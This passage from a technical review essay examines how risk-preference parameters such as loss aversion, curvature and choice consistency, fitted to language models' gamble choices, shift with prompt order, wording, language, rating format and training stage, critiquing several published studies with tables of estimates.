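| DeepSeek, prediction | fictitious play | 40% | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | reinforcement learning | 5% | 59% | 4% | 9% |
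| GPT-4.1, prediction | influence play | 47% | 44% | 70% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, prediction | influence play | 23% | 26% | 22% | 29% |
| GPT-5 | influence play | 34% | 32% | 53% | 43% |

Gemini without the prediction prompt is missing because no learning formula beat the constant probability. Among the language models, only GPT-4.1 with the prediction prompt had a winning formula that reproduced all three of the work rate, the switching rate and the average payoff. For people, influence play reproduced all three.

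The formula that won the comparison for DeepSeek simulated a player that worked in two-thirds of the rounds, whereas DeepSeek almost always shirked. It could still win because the comparison scores one prediction at a time, given what had actually happened up to that point. After a long series of shirking, the formula predicts more shirking and is usually right. In a simulation, each choice depends instead on the simulated player's own earlier choices. That player sometimes works, learns from the rewards and gradually works more.

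The improvement in fit did not indicate which model would fail. Reinforcement learning, which failed, beat the constant probability by about 100 units of log-likelihood over some 7,500 choices by DeepSeek, while influence play beat it by only 60 over about 10,000 choices by people.

None of the four candidate models included perseveration, a tendency to repeat the last choice. If DeepSeek had worked in a random 1.4% of rounds, it would have switched choices in about 2.8% of all rounds, but it switched in only 0.4%. Reinforcement learning may have fit best because it was the only candidate that could reproduce this repetition, which would make it the best of a poor set. The obvious addition would be a model with perseveration. Until someone tests one, DeepSeek's fitted learning rate in this game is weak evidence that it learned anything.

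Whether a model passes a posterior predictive check depends on which statistics the researcher compares and how close they have to be. A margin of 0.05 is strict for a switching rate of 50%, but DeepSeek switches so rarely that a formula could predict ten times its real rate and still pass. For gambles, most formulas can match the overall acceptance rate, so a better check compares real and simulated acceptance at each ratio of gain to loss, and separately for ties. In the Marks and Vollberg data, expected value would fail on the ties, where most of the language models usually declined the gamble.

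## How estimates change with prompt and context

A choice model can match all of a language model's answers to one prompt, but its estimated parameters can still change when the same gambles appear in another order, in words instead of numbers, or in another language. Some of these changes come from response biases unrelated to risk.

### How a habit turns into a risk attitude

Suppose a language model values gambles at their average payout (ρ = 1, β = 1) but also tends to pick whichever option comes first. The habit adds a term to the softmax rule:

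P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β × [V(gamble) − V(sure)] + h × D)))

D is +1 when the gamble comes first and −1 when it comes second, and h is the strength of the habit of choosing the first option. If h is 1 and the gamble always comes first, a 50% chance of £12 ties with a sure £7, because the habit makes up for the £1 difference between £7 and the gamble's average value of £6. An analyst who leaves out h would fit this tie with a curvature of ρ = 1.29, which means risk-seeking. If the gamble always comes second, the tie is at £5 and the fitted ρ is 0.79, which looks like ordinary risk aversion.

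The size of the error depends on the stakes. With amounts ten times as large and the same β, the gamble ties with £61 instead of £60, and the estimated ρ is 1.02. The analyst might then report that the model becomes less risk-seeking as the stakes rise.

The usual remedy is counterbalancing, or putting the gamble first in half the questions. The tie then returns to £6 for any h, which corrects the estimate of ρ but not that of β. Against a sure £5, the model takes the gamble 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. Fitting a formula without h to the 69% average gives a β of 0.80. If h were 3, the estimate of β would fall to 0.20, and a strong habit would be mistaken for very inconsistent choice.

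Adding h to the fit also recovers β, but the data must still include both orders. If the gamble always comes first, D never changes and h is hard to distinguish from a general liking for gambles. Similarly, if the first option is always called A, h combines the effects of position and letter, and separating them requires swapping the letters independently of the order.

In the lottery prompt that Wang and colleagues print, the riskier lottery, U, comes first, but the closing instruction names the label K before U. They shuffled the questions but don't mention swapping the two lotteries within a question. A model that tends to choose the first lottery would therefore look risk-seeking, and one that tends to answer with the label named first would look cautious. A mild preference for the letter K could also explain why Qwen2.5-7B seems insensitive to the prize in the first list.

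### Stated odds and outcome histories

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, varied several features of the prompt in one experiment. They gave 20 language models three pairs of gambles, such as an 80% chance of 5,000 against a certain 3,500. Each pair appeared as wins and as losses, in both orders, and with three instructions about explaining the answer. The odds were given as percentages or as a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs. This made 324 questions per model, each asked ten times. A group of 360 people chose between the same gambles.

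Among the frontier models, the reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro) mostly chose the option with the higher expected payoff. Their choice rates correlated at 0.86 to 1.00 with those of a chooser who always does so. The correlations were below 0.5 for the conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5). Ge and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to training in mathematical reasoning.

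The main choice model has no λ and uses separate β parameters for gains and losses. It restricts every parameter to between 0.01 and 1,000. Each cell in the table gives the estimate with stated odds, then the estimate with histories.

| Chooser | ρ | γ | β for gains | β for losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 → 1.01 | 0.81 → 0.99 | 1,000 → 460 | 802 → 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.86 → 0.99 | 0.81 → 1.00 | 832 → 1,000 | 711 → 346 |
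| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.81 → 0.98 | 0.84 → 0.99 | 815 → 147 | 857 → 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 → 1.07 | 0.80 → 0.98 | 221 → 4.8 | 244 → 23 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.86 → 0.83 | 0.82 → 0.72 | 181 → 11 | 149 → 0.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.93 → 1.57 | 0.89 → 0.82 | 27 → 2.6 | 42 → 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 → 1.53 | 2.17 → 0.74 | 205 → 0.01 | 0.01 → 39 |
| People | 0.87 → 0.98 | 0.79 → 0.92 | 96 → 7 | 0.01 → 7 |

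The clearest change is in β. For Claude Haiku, β for gains fell by a factor of 46, while β for the reasoning models stayed in the range where choices are close to deterministic. GPT-4.1 went from choosing almost randomly about losses to choosing almost randomly about gains. Ge and colleagues use the ratio of the two βs as a proxy for loss aversion, and for GPT-4.1 that ratio rose from almost zero to 3,900. Both values depend on a β at the lower limit, so we can learn little from either about how GPT-4.1 weighs a loss against a gain.

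The changes in ρ and γ are harder to trust. GPT-5.1 seems to move from mild risk aversion to neutrality, but its interval for ρ with stated odds runs from 1.28 to 1.35, which excludes the estimate of 0.87. This is probably because three pairs of gambles can't determine these parameters. A ρ of 0.87 with a γ of 0.81 predicts choosing the gamble with the higher expected payoff in all three pairs, and so does a ρ of 1.33 with a γ of 1.16. The fit could therefore classify a model that always maximises expected payoff as either risk-averse or risk-seeking. Ge and colleagues advise using the parameters only for broad comparisons.

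The choices themselves do differ between the two formats. With histories, all the frontier models moved away from expected payoff, and the conversational ones moved much further. Most of the open reasoning models also moved a long way, so training for reasoning doesn't guarantee consistent choices across formats. People instead moved towards expected payoff. Prompt length probably isn't the cause, since many models came closer to expected payoff with 100 payoffs than with 20.

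When a prompt shows a history of payoffs, the fit should use the frequencies in that history rather than the odds that generated it. An option that wins 10% of the time shows no wins in 12% of histories of 20 payoffs, and a sensible chooser who saw such a history would reject the option. Ge and colleagues probably used the observed frequencies, since their formula fits the reasoning models almost perfectly.

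### Order, gains and losses, and explanations

Swapping the two options or turning wins into losses hardly affected the frontier reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational ones. Ge and colleagues were surprised that people were more consistent than the conversational models under both changes.

The gain–loss result is less surprising given how the score is calculated. The score is one minus the average gap between the rate of choosing an option as a win and the rate of rejecting it as a loss. Someone who always maximises expected payoff gets a perfect score, and so does someone who takes a sure gain but gambles to avoid a sure loss, which is the pattern prospect theory was developed to explain. A group that splits evenly on every question would also score perfectly. Choosers score low when they pick the same option in both versions, which they may do because it comes first.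 A preference for one position can therefore lower both scores, and some of the apparent sensitivity to losses may be the order effect.

For most models, asking for a one-sentence explanation brought choices closer to expected payoff than asking for no explanation. Asking for a mathematical explanation often gave worse results than asking for a single sentence. Both kinds of explanation moved Claude Haiku's choices further from expected payoff, while the choices of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 barely changed.

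The instruction asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation. A model that answers in that order chooses before it explains, so the explanation can't have improved the choice. Asking for an explanation may itself have changed the answer, or some models may have reasoned first. Ge and colleagues did not test answering first and explaining first separately.

One test used three openings for the prompt ("You will be provided with", "Here are" and "Please consider") on eight of the models. Across these wordings, the choices of two reasoning models had an average correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.31 for a reasoning model and a conversational model. The grouping into reasoning and conversational models is therefore robust to small changes in wording, but the test doesn't show that any single model's ρ or γ would stay stable if the whole prompt were rewritten.

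### Words in place of percentages

Wang and colleagues tested whether parameters stay stable when probabilities are given in words instead of numbers. They first measured the percentage that each language model treated as equivalent to each phrase. The model chose between, for example, a "highly likely" $100 and a stated percentage chance of $100. They varied the stated chance from 5% to 95% and set the phrase's value at the percentage where the model chose each option half the time. They then put pairs of phrases into the lottery lists and scaled each pair's values to add up to 100%.

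The experiment had four rounds and used five open models. Round 1 used phrases for the safer lottery in the two lists about gains, and round 2 used phrases for the safer lottery in all three lists. Round 3 used phrases only for the riskier lottery, and round 4 used them for both lotteries.

| Language model | Parameter | Percentages | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
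| Llama-3.1-8B | ρ | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| | λ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| | γ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.02 | 1.48 |
| Mistral-7B | ρ | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| | λ | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.26 | 0.27 |
| | γ | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ρ | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| | λ | 0.01 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| | γ | 3.65 | 1.16 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 0.99 |
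| Qwen2.5-14B | ρ | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| | λ | 1.91 | 1.92 | 2.85 | 2.19 | 2.53 |
| | γ | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.46 | 1.74 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ρ | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| | λ | 1.21 | 1.34 | 0.95 | 2.01 | 1.82 |
| | γ | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

Curvature stayed fairly steady, except for Qwen2.5-7B, but loss aversion did not. Wang and colleagues describe the larger models as more stable, but Qwen2.5-32B's λ ranged from 0.95 (no loss aversion) to 2.01 (close to the human benchmark of 2.25).

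In round 1, the third list kept its percentages, and only that list helps estimate λ, so λ should have stayed about the same. Qwen2.5-14B's did, but Mistral's fell from 0.57 to 0.01, and the intervals don't overlap. The small rise in Mistral's ρ can't easily explain this drop, so Mistral probably answered the unchanged questions differently. This may be because each prompt included the model's recent decisions, so phrases in the other lists could influence its answers to the third.

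The large changes in γ depend on how well the phrases matched the percentages they replaced. For Llama, "very unlikely" replaced a 10% chance, but its scaled value was 26%. Going by Wang and colleagues' description, the fit uses the scaled value. Llama's γ roughly doubled, from 0.75 with percentages to 1.48 with phrases, but the big prize's decision weight was about 0.16 in both cases.

Qwen2.5-14B gives cleaner evidence because its phrase for 10% had a scaled value of 10.7%, which is nearly the same chance. The estimated weight on that chance fell from 0.12 when the prompt used percentages to 0.02 when it used words in round 4. However, the 0.12 estimate is unreliable because prospect theory fitted the model's original answers poorly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.07 compared with 0.34 in round 4.

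Qwen2.5-7B also valued "likely" at about 5%, lower than "highly unlikely" at 19%. It apparently preferred a stated 5% chance to a "likely" one about half the time. The model may avoid vague wording, but the numerical option in that task was always labeled K and listed first, so a bias toward that label or position could also have lowered the values.

Wang and colleagues found no interpretable pattern in the shifts. They conclude that a fitted parameter should not count as a stable measure of risk preference until it has held up in both formats.

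### Rating outcomes alone or together

Marks and Vollberg found a much more regular effect in the language models' ratings of feelings, which ranged from −50 to +50. Two models rated the outcomes in three ways: each outcome in its own prompt, one at a time with earlier ratings visible, or all in one numbered list. Marks and Vollberg fitted a curve of the form scale × amount^exponent to the ratings. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the fitted curves.

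| Language model | Outcomes rated | Exponent, gains | Exponent, losses | Rating of a £1 win | Rating of a £12 win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano | alone | 0.16 | 0.17 | 27 | 40 |
| gpt-5-nano | earlier ratings in view | 0.34 | 0.45 | 21 | 48 |
| gpt-5-nano | all together | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.6 | 18 |
| kimi-k2.5 | alone | 0.20 | 0.17 | 18 | 30 |
| kimi-k2.5 | earlier ratings in view | 0.56 | 0.53 | 11 | 44 |
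| kimi-k2.5 | all together | 0.96 | 0.87 | 4.6 | 50 |

Doubling a win raised the models' ratings by only 12% to 15% when they rated each outcome separately, but nearly doubled the ratings when they rated all the outcomes together. Marks and Vollberg suggest that a model shown other amounts spreads its ratings across the scale. This fits kimi-k2.5 well, since its curve reaches the top of the scale at £12, the largest amount.

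It describes gpt-5-nano less well, because its average rating for £12 was only 18. In that condition, some runs may just have repeated the amounts, giving 5 for £5, which produces an exponent of exactly 1 without any judgement about feelings. The quality checks tested for such copying and flagged a negligible number of answers in every condition except this one. Removing the flagged answers did not change the overall conclusions.

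The numbered list also changed the answer format, which could by itself encourage evenly spaced ratings. Keeping earlier ratings in view avoided this problem and still raised the exponents, though individual runs varied from nearly straight lines to nearly flat steps.

The balance between gains and losses was less predictable. When outcomes were rated alone, both models scored a £1 win higher than a £1 loss, the reverse of loss aversion. In the joint list, the gap disappeared for gpt-5-nano, while kimi-k2.5 scored the loss higher. The models' choices depended less on the format. Across the same three conditions, the loss-aversion parameter λ stayed between 1.07 and 1.28 for kimi-k2.5 and between 1.005 and 1.04 for gpt-5-nano. An extra list of outcomes may affect choices less because a choice already puts at least two outcomes side by side.

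### English and Chinese prompts

In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, to play people who had answered lottery surveys. Each prompt gave a real respondent's age, gender, education, income and city. They ran the Hong Kong and Nanjing prompts in both English and Chinese. They report risk aversion as r, one minus the curvature exponent, so 0 is risk-neutral and higher values are more risk-averse.

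| City | People | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | o1-mini, English | o1-mini, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 1.65 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

In all four comparisons, the Chinese prompt gave a result further from the human one. Song and colleagues suggest that the models understand Chinese cultural cues less well because their training data is mostly English. But only one of the four shifts is large. In the Nanjing survey, the chance of the larger payoff rises by ten percentage points with each question. A chooser with r = 0.36 switches to the riskier lottery at the sixth question, and one with r = 0.95 at the eighth.

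The study used one Chinese translation of one English prompt, so it can't separate the effect of language from the effect of wording. Two English paraphrases might also have given different values of r. Testing several versions of the prompt in each language would show whether the gap between languages is larger than the gaps within them.

### Lawful shifts and noise

A defender of these models can reply that human preferences also change with the way a question is put. People reverse their preferences when they judge options together rather than separately, and psychologists have long argued that people construct many of their preferences when asked. The human parameters in the study by Ge and colleagues also changed with the format. People would therefore also fail a standard that required a stable λ across every prompt.

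This is a good reply to the claim that context-dependence makes the parameters meaningless, but it works only for shifts that are regular enough to predict. It also doesn't show that the language models' shifts are human-like. Marks and Vollberg note that comparing gains with losses brings out loss aversion in people but tended to shrink the gain–loss gap in their language models.

To test whether format has a consistent effect, a researcher can use several wordings of each format. Suppose three versions of a prompt with percentages give λ values of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and three versions with phrases give 1.8, 1.9 and 2.0. The formats differ by 0.7 on average, with a standard error of about 0.08. It would then be reasonable to add a term for format to the choice model and check its predictions on a new wording. If the values were instead 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8 with percentages and 1.1, 1.9 and 2.7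 with phrases, the average difference would still be 0.7, but the standard error would be 0.58, so the difference could easily be noise from the choice of words. A study with only one wording per format might get 1.2 and 1.9 in either case, with narrow intervals around both.

The rating results come closest to passing such a test. In the stock-trading version, which used a different story and percentage moves instead of pounds, the exponents were 0.26 to 0.43 for outcomes rated alone, 0.52 to 0.68 for outcomes rated with earlier ratings in view, and 0.98 to 0.99 for outcomes rated together. A researcher could model this by letting the exponent depend on how many other outcomes the prompt contains, then test the model with five, ten or twenty earlier ratings. The shifts with verbal probabilities first need a more basic check that repeats each round with other phrases to which the same language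 model assigns the same value.

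## What training puts into the estimates

Changing the prompt can only bring out tendencies that a language model acquired in training. Developers first train a network to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. They then tune it to follow instructions and to give answers that people approve of. Many recent models also get extensive training on mathematical problems.

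Training could affect the fitted parameters in several ways. The training text includes the classic experiments on loss aversion, the many papers about them, and ordinary people's complaints about losing money. Training for approval rewards what raters like, which might be caution or cheerfulness. Mathematical training teaches a model to multiply payoffs by their probabilities. The table shows the expected effect of each influence alone.

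| Influence | λ | ρ | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about human choices | above 1, perhaps near 2 | below 1 | low, because the text mixes many people's choices |
| Tuning on approval | above 1 if raters like caution, below 1 if they like optimism | below 1 if raters like caution | higher, because tuning favours one kind of answer |
| Mathematical training | 1 | 1 | high |

The predictions for mathematical training are specific enough to test. Training on human approval could raise or lower λ, the loss-aversion parameter, so researchers could use it to explain almost any result after the fact.

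### Telling a model how people chose

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested how readily models copy a bias that the prompt describes. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about an invented experiment in which people accepted or rejected six coin-toss lotteries. Each lottery paid $6 on one side of the coin and cost between $2 and $7 on the other. In the loss-averse version, 60% of people accepted a possible loss of $2 and 25% accepted a loss of $6. In the gain-seeking version, the figures were 100% and 65%. Each model then answered the same six questions in 100 separate sessions per condition.

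They calculated λ without a softmax rule. If the largest loss accepted in a run is $4 and the smallest rejected is $5, λ is the average of 6/4 and 6/5, or 1.35. The table gives the average λ when the number of participants given in the prompt was 10,583, then when it was 43.

| Language model | People described as loss-averse | People described as gain-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.26, 1.22 | 1.07, 1.07 |
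| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.74, 1.74 | 0.94, 0.93 |

Qwen seems to have copied the majority almost exactly. In the loss-averse version, people split evenly at a loss of $3 and mostly rejected $4, and a run that stops accepting at the same point gets a λ of 1.75. In the gain-seeking version, most people accepted a loss of $6 and rejected $7, which gives a λ of 0.93. The size of the invented sample made almost no difference to either model.

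The change in λ is a better measure of the effect here than the regression coefficient that Yechiam and Tarabeih report. Their coefficient of 17.92 implies an odds ratio of about 60 million, probably because of complete separation.

Two other experiments used two invented currencies of equal value. In one, the prompt reported that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, which shows a liking for Tenits. In the other, people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, as anyone indifferent between the currencies would. Both reports made the models favour Tenits, by 0.61 and 0.72 standard deviations respectively, so the models responded to which currency people chose, whether or not the choice showed a liking for it.

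In the last experiment, the models read abstracts of real meta-analyses instead of invented results. GPT-4o's λ was 1.79 after an abstract reporting an average human λ of 1.96, and 1.04 after one reporting 1.07. It accepted about twice as many lotteries after the second abstract. Qwen accepted only 9% more, and its λ fell from 1.17 to 1.05. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies for language models.

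The experiments support a narrower claim because they described the bias in the prompt, not in the training data. The prompts with abstracts also told the model to use only the information provided, so a model that followed this instruction would have to answer as the abstract implied. With no abstract, GPT-4o's λ was 1.09, even though its training text almost certainly described loss aversion many times. This suggests that descriptions of a bias in the training data affect choices much less than a description in the prompt.

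The effect also depended on the format. When GPT-4o answered all the lotteries together, the described behaviour changed its answers only where the gain and loss were equal, so copying people did not lower the average payoff.

### Base models and their tuned versions

Comparing a base model with its tuned version is a more direct way to find out where a tendency comes from. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that tuned models showed stronger biases, including the certainty effect, the extra weight people give to a sure outcome. The models it tested are now old. One of them, Flan-T5, was tuned on example tasks rather than human ratings, so training on human approval can't fully explain the stronger biases.

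Such comparisons can mislead if chance in the tuning process also matters. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tuned the same base models on the same instructions with different random seeds and measured how much 32 biases varied. It then tested whether models grouped together by their pretraining or by their instruction data, and concluded that the biases come mainly from pretraining, though finetuning shifts them. Nobody seems to have applied this design to fitted values of λ or ρ.

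Marks and Vollberg tested one base model, llama-3.1-405b, by having it rate how gains and losses would feel. The scale of its fitted curve (the predicted rating for £1) was 36.9 for gains and 28.3 for losses. Eight of the nine tuned models also had a larger scale for gains, by 1.2 to 24.3 points. The asymmetry appears in the base model too, so tuning towards agreeable language can't be its only source. Marks and Vollberg suggest it could come from the training text, because positive emotion words are more common than negative ones in many languages.

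They call this evidence preliminary, and it is limited. It comes from one model, since withdrawn, and the gain scale was larger in only 62% of that model's 60 runs. The model also answered older prompts that didn't state the 50% chance of winning. Its closest tuned relative in the study, llama-3.1-70b, was the one exception among the nine. The evidence also consists of ratings of feelings, which did not carry over to choices in the tuned models, so we can't infer the base model's λ from them.

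Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, did collect choices from base models. (They are not the researchers behind the lottery lists or the two-planet task.) They fitted several value formulas, including prospect theory, to choices between lotteries and tested the best one on new choices. They also gave each model a 13-question survey of risk tolerance, with prompts that encouraged either boldness or caution. The last column is the difference between the two survey scores.

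| Language model | New choices predicted | Bold minus cautious score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 70% | 9.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 94% | 27.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60% | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 75% | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 83% | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 74% | 8.4 |

Instruction tuning made the choices easier to predict, as expected if tuning raises β, but it also made the survey answers depend more on the prompt. A tuned model's risk parameters may therefore be precise for one prompt and quite different for another. Both models in the mimicry study were instruction-tuned, so they may have been especially likely to follow what the prompt told them.

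Yikai Wang and colleagues conclude that base models and models tuned on human feedback fit the formulas less well than instruction-tuned ones. The human-feedback label apparently refers to the Qwen maths model and the DeepSeek model, which learned from a larger model's reasoning, so the comparison is a poor test of the effect of training on human feedback. The result is also some evidence against the idea that mathematical training produces consistent choices, though they mention that reasoning models often failed to reach a final answer.

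### The stage where expected value appears

Ge and colleagues found much clearer effects of mathematical training when they compared related open models. With stated odds, β for gains was 57 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and reached the upper limit of 1,000 for the maths version. β for losses was 0.01 for the Instruct model and 403 for the maths version. The two versions of Qwen3-30B differed in the same way.

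Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, could also be tested at checkpoints, which are copies saved between training stages. The first stage of tuning trains the model on example answers. The next, direct preference optimisation, trains it on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. The last is reinforcement learning. Each cell in the table gives β for gains, then for losses.

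| Olmo-3-7B after | Conversational version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| example answers | 309, 130 | 1,000, 509 |
| preference pairs | 320, 142 | 1,000, 1,000 |
| reinforcement learning | 215, 121 | 1,000, 1,000 |

The two versions already differ after the first stage, and the later stages change little. Ge and colleagues suggest that the difference comes mainly from the example answers. Training on preferences had no systematic effect, which is some evidence against the approval explanation, although preference pairs don't always come from human raters.

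However, the developers built the conversational version from the first checkpoint of the reasoning version. It had therefore already received the training associated with near-perfect expected-value choices, and the conversational examples then lowered its β. Those examples may have weakened the model's ability to choose by expected value, or only taught it to answer without working through the problem first. If the second explanation is right, asking the conversational version to reason at length before it answers should remove most of the difference in β.

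The estimates of curvature (ρ) fit the prediction less well. The reasoning version's ρ was 1.33, further from 1 than the conversational version's 0.88. But the three pairs of gambles can't determine ρ, so only the change in β is informative.

### Sports, careers and border disputes

Choices between options with the same expected value are good for detecting other influences, because calculating expected value doesn't favor any option. Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, wrote new scenarios with such choices for five models. Each scenario offered a sure 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point or a 25% chance of 2 points, and had a gain version and a loss version. Payne scored the options 0, 1 and 2 for risk and compared the average scores, without fitting λ or ρ.

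In a championship match, the models took the riskiest option 86% of the time when their team was behind and 1% of the time when the score was level. In most of the military scenarios, they also took more risk in the loss version, but the shift was smaller. In a scenario about changing careers, they took less risk in the loss version, choosing the safe option 87% of the time, compared with 42% in the gain version.

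Payne concludes that prospect theory emerges from the language of the scenarios. The reversal is a problem for this conclusion, since the odds and points were the same throughout and one set of prospect-theory parameters can't produce opposite shifts. Tactics are also a simpler explanation of the sports result. Half a point can win a level match but is no use to a team 15 points behind with two minutes left, so options with equal expected points aren't equally good tactics. The models may have learned from text how coaches, job seekers and diplomats behave, which would be a real effect of training but not a general attitude to losses.

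When Payne rewrote the scenarios in symbols, GPT-4o and o3 were indifferent between the options every time. This shows that the wording matters, but in its printed reasoning o3 assumed that value is linear in the outcome. Under that assumption, equal expected values imply indifference, so o3's answers can't show whether it would otherwise have been averse to losses.

### Whether models recognise the questions

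A model might also give human-looking answers because it has already seen the question and the published results. One of o3's answers to the symbolic problems referred to the "(prospect-theory) value function", so new wording doesn't necessarily hide the purpose of a test.

Ge and colleagues changed the classic gambles to make memorisation less likely, but one pair stayed very close to the original. Kahneman and Tversky offered a 33% chance of 2,500 or a 34% chance of 2,400. Ge and colleagues kept the same chances and divided the amounts by 25, giving 100 and 96. Neither they nor Payne also ran the published problems, so their results can't show how much recognition matters.

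*Seeing Is Locating* (2026), a study of a different subject, shows why a test for memorisation needs a control. It checked whether two models had memorised published descriptions of places by asking them to pick the original text from among altered versions, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. GPT-6 Luna favoured the original for 47.2% of the published descriptions, but it did exactly the same for descriptions that had never been published, so it probably preferred unaltered text rather than remembering the originals.

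For lotteries, a researcher could pair each published problem with new ones that have the same payoff ratios and similar odds. If λ is near 2 for the published problems and near 1 for the new ones, the model is probably repeating known results. The lottery lists from 2010 give a little indirect evidence against such repetition. Their questions and human estimates had been public for years, yet the language models' λ ranged from 0.01 to 4.00, whereas repeating the human results would have produced values close to the human estimates.

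### Learned dispositions and new problems

I don't think training's influence on the parameters counts against them. People also learn some of their attitudes to risk, from their parents or from losing money, and we don't call those attitudes fake. If a model turns down risky bets because of its training, a customer whose money it manages will still notice the effect. The important question is whether the behaviour extends to problems unlike those in training.

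Models trained to have specific preferences give a partial answer, because the researcher knows exactly what the training contained. Buchanan and Foster tuned an open model to chosen levels of risk aversion, and its portfolio choices closely matched the targets. Yikai Wang and colleagues trained six models on lottery choices generated by prospect theory, with the classic ρ of 0.88 and λ of 2.25. The models then made the intended choice in 85% to 93% of new two-option questions and 71% to 79% of four-option questions, a format they had not seen in training. Guessing would score 25%, and the formula that generated the choices would score only 84%.

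The preference carried over less well outside finance. A model trained in a similar way to seek risk, using another formula, gave bolder answers about money, but its answers about health, ethics and social life changed much less. A fitted λ might therefore predict a trading agent's next trade well but its medical advice poorly.

Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) provide the most relevant test for preferences that nobody deliberately instilled, in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*. They wrote many versions of seven economic tasks, including a lottery choice, changing the story but not the payoffs. They fitted a behavioural model to a language model's choices in some versions and used it to predict choices in another. They then compared those predictions with those of the same behavioural model fitted directly to the new version. If the language model responded only to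 the payoffs, both sets of predictions should be equally accurate.

The transferred fits often predicted worse. Written reasoning helped on average but not in every case, and DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model tested, did better than the others. Mathematical training should produce this result, since a gamble's expected value doesn't depend on the story used to describe it.

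## Whether a fitted parameter describes a disposition

Even when parameters fitted to a language model's choices in one story predict its choices in another, they may not describe the model's character. Researchers have interpreted such parameters in three ways.

On the property reading, a parameter describes something in the system that exists before testing and helps cause the system's choices. Wang and colleagues lean towards this reading when they attribute the high β in their two-planet task to genuine determinism, and Coda-Forno and colleagues do too when they infer strong built-in biases from learning rates.

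One interpretation is that a fitted parameter only summarizes a set of choices and implies nothing about what produced them. The 2025 comparison of exploration in people and language models describes its estimates as a projection of the choices, and Ge and colleagues advise using their estimates only for broad comparisons.

On the setting reading, the experimenter sets a parameter through the prompt. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, gave four language models one of six investor profiles and offered them 50:50 gambles with a possible loss of $100. The average λ was 1.12 for an analytical investor who decides by expected value, and 3.00 for one who finds losses particularly painful. That difference is more than twice the range of λ across the nine chat models that Marks and Vollberg tested. The result shows that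 a prompt can set λ, but not what λ would be without an assigned profile, because the 1.12 that Yee and Koh call the baseline also came from an instruction.

A fitted parameter only has to fit the choices to serve as a summary of them, and it only has to respond reliably to the prompt to count as a setting. Calling it a property of the language model requires more. Its value should stay the same over time and under different wordings, and different ways of measuring it should agree. It should also predict what the language model does in other tasks, and it should correspond to something inside the network that changes the choices when altered.

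### Stability under rewording and updates

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, gave four recent models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. They repeated each question 50 times and estimated the gamble's certainty equivalent. They then rewrote the prompt in 37 ways that kept its content and in 31 ways that added a sentence, such as a warning that a financial adviser would review the answer.

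The table shows how much the certainty equivalent varies, in tokens. The first row is a standard deviation across repeats, and the other rows are the largest differences between versions. For the reworded prompts and added sentences, those differences cover only the most similar 80% of versions.

| What varied | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeats) | 0.312 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
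| Wording of the prompt | 0.860 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Added sentence | 0.907 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Order of options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amounts shown together or separately | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 |

Opus 5 has the largest spread of the four on these measures, so it is the least stable, although the accompanying text calls it the most stable. A drop of 1.459 tokens from a neutral 10 would lower the curvature (ρ) implied by the answers from 1 to 0.81.

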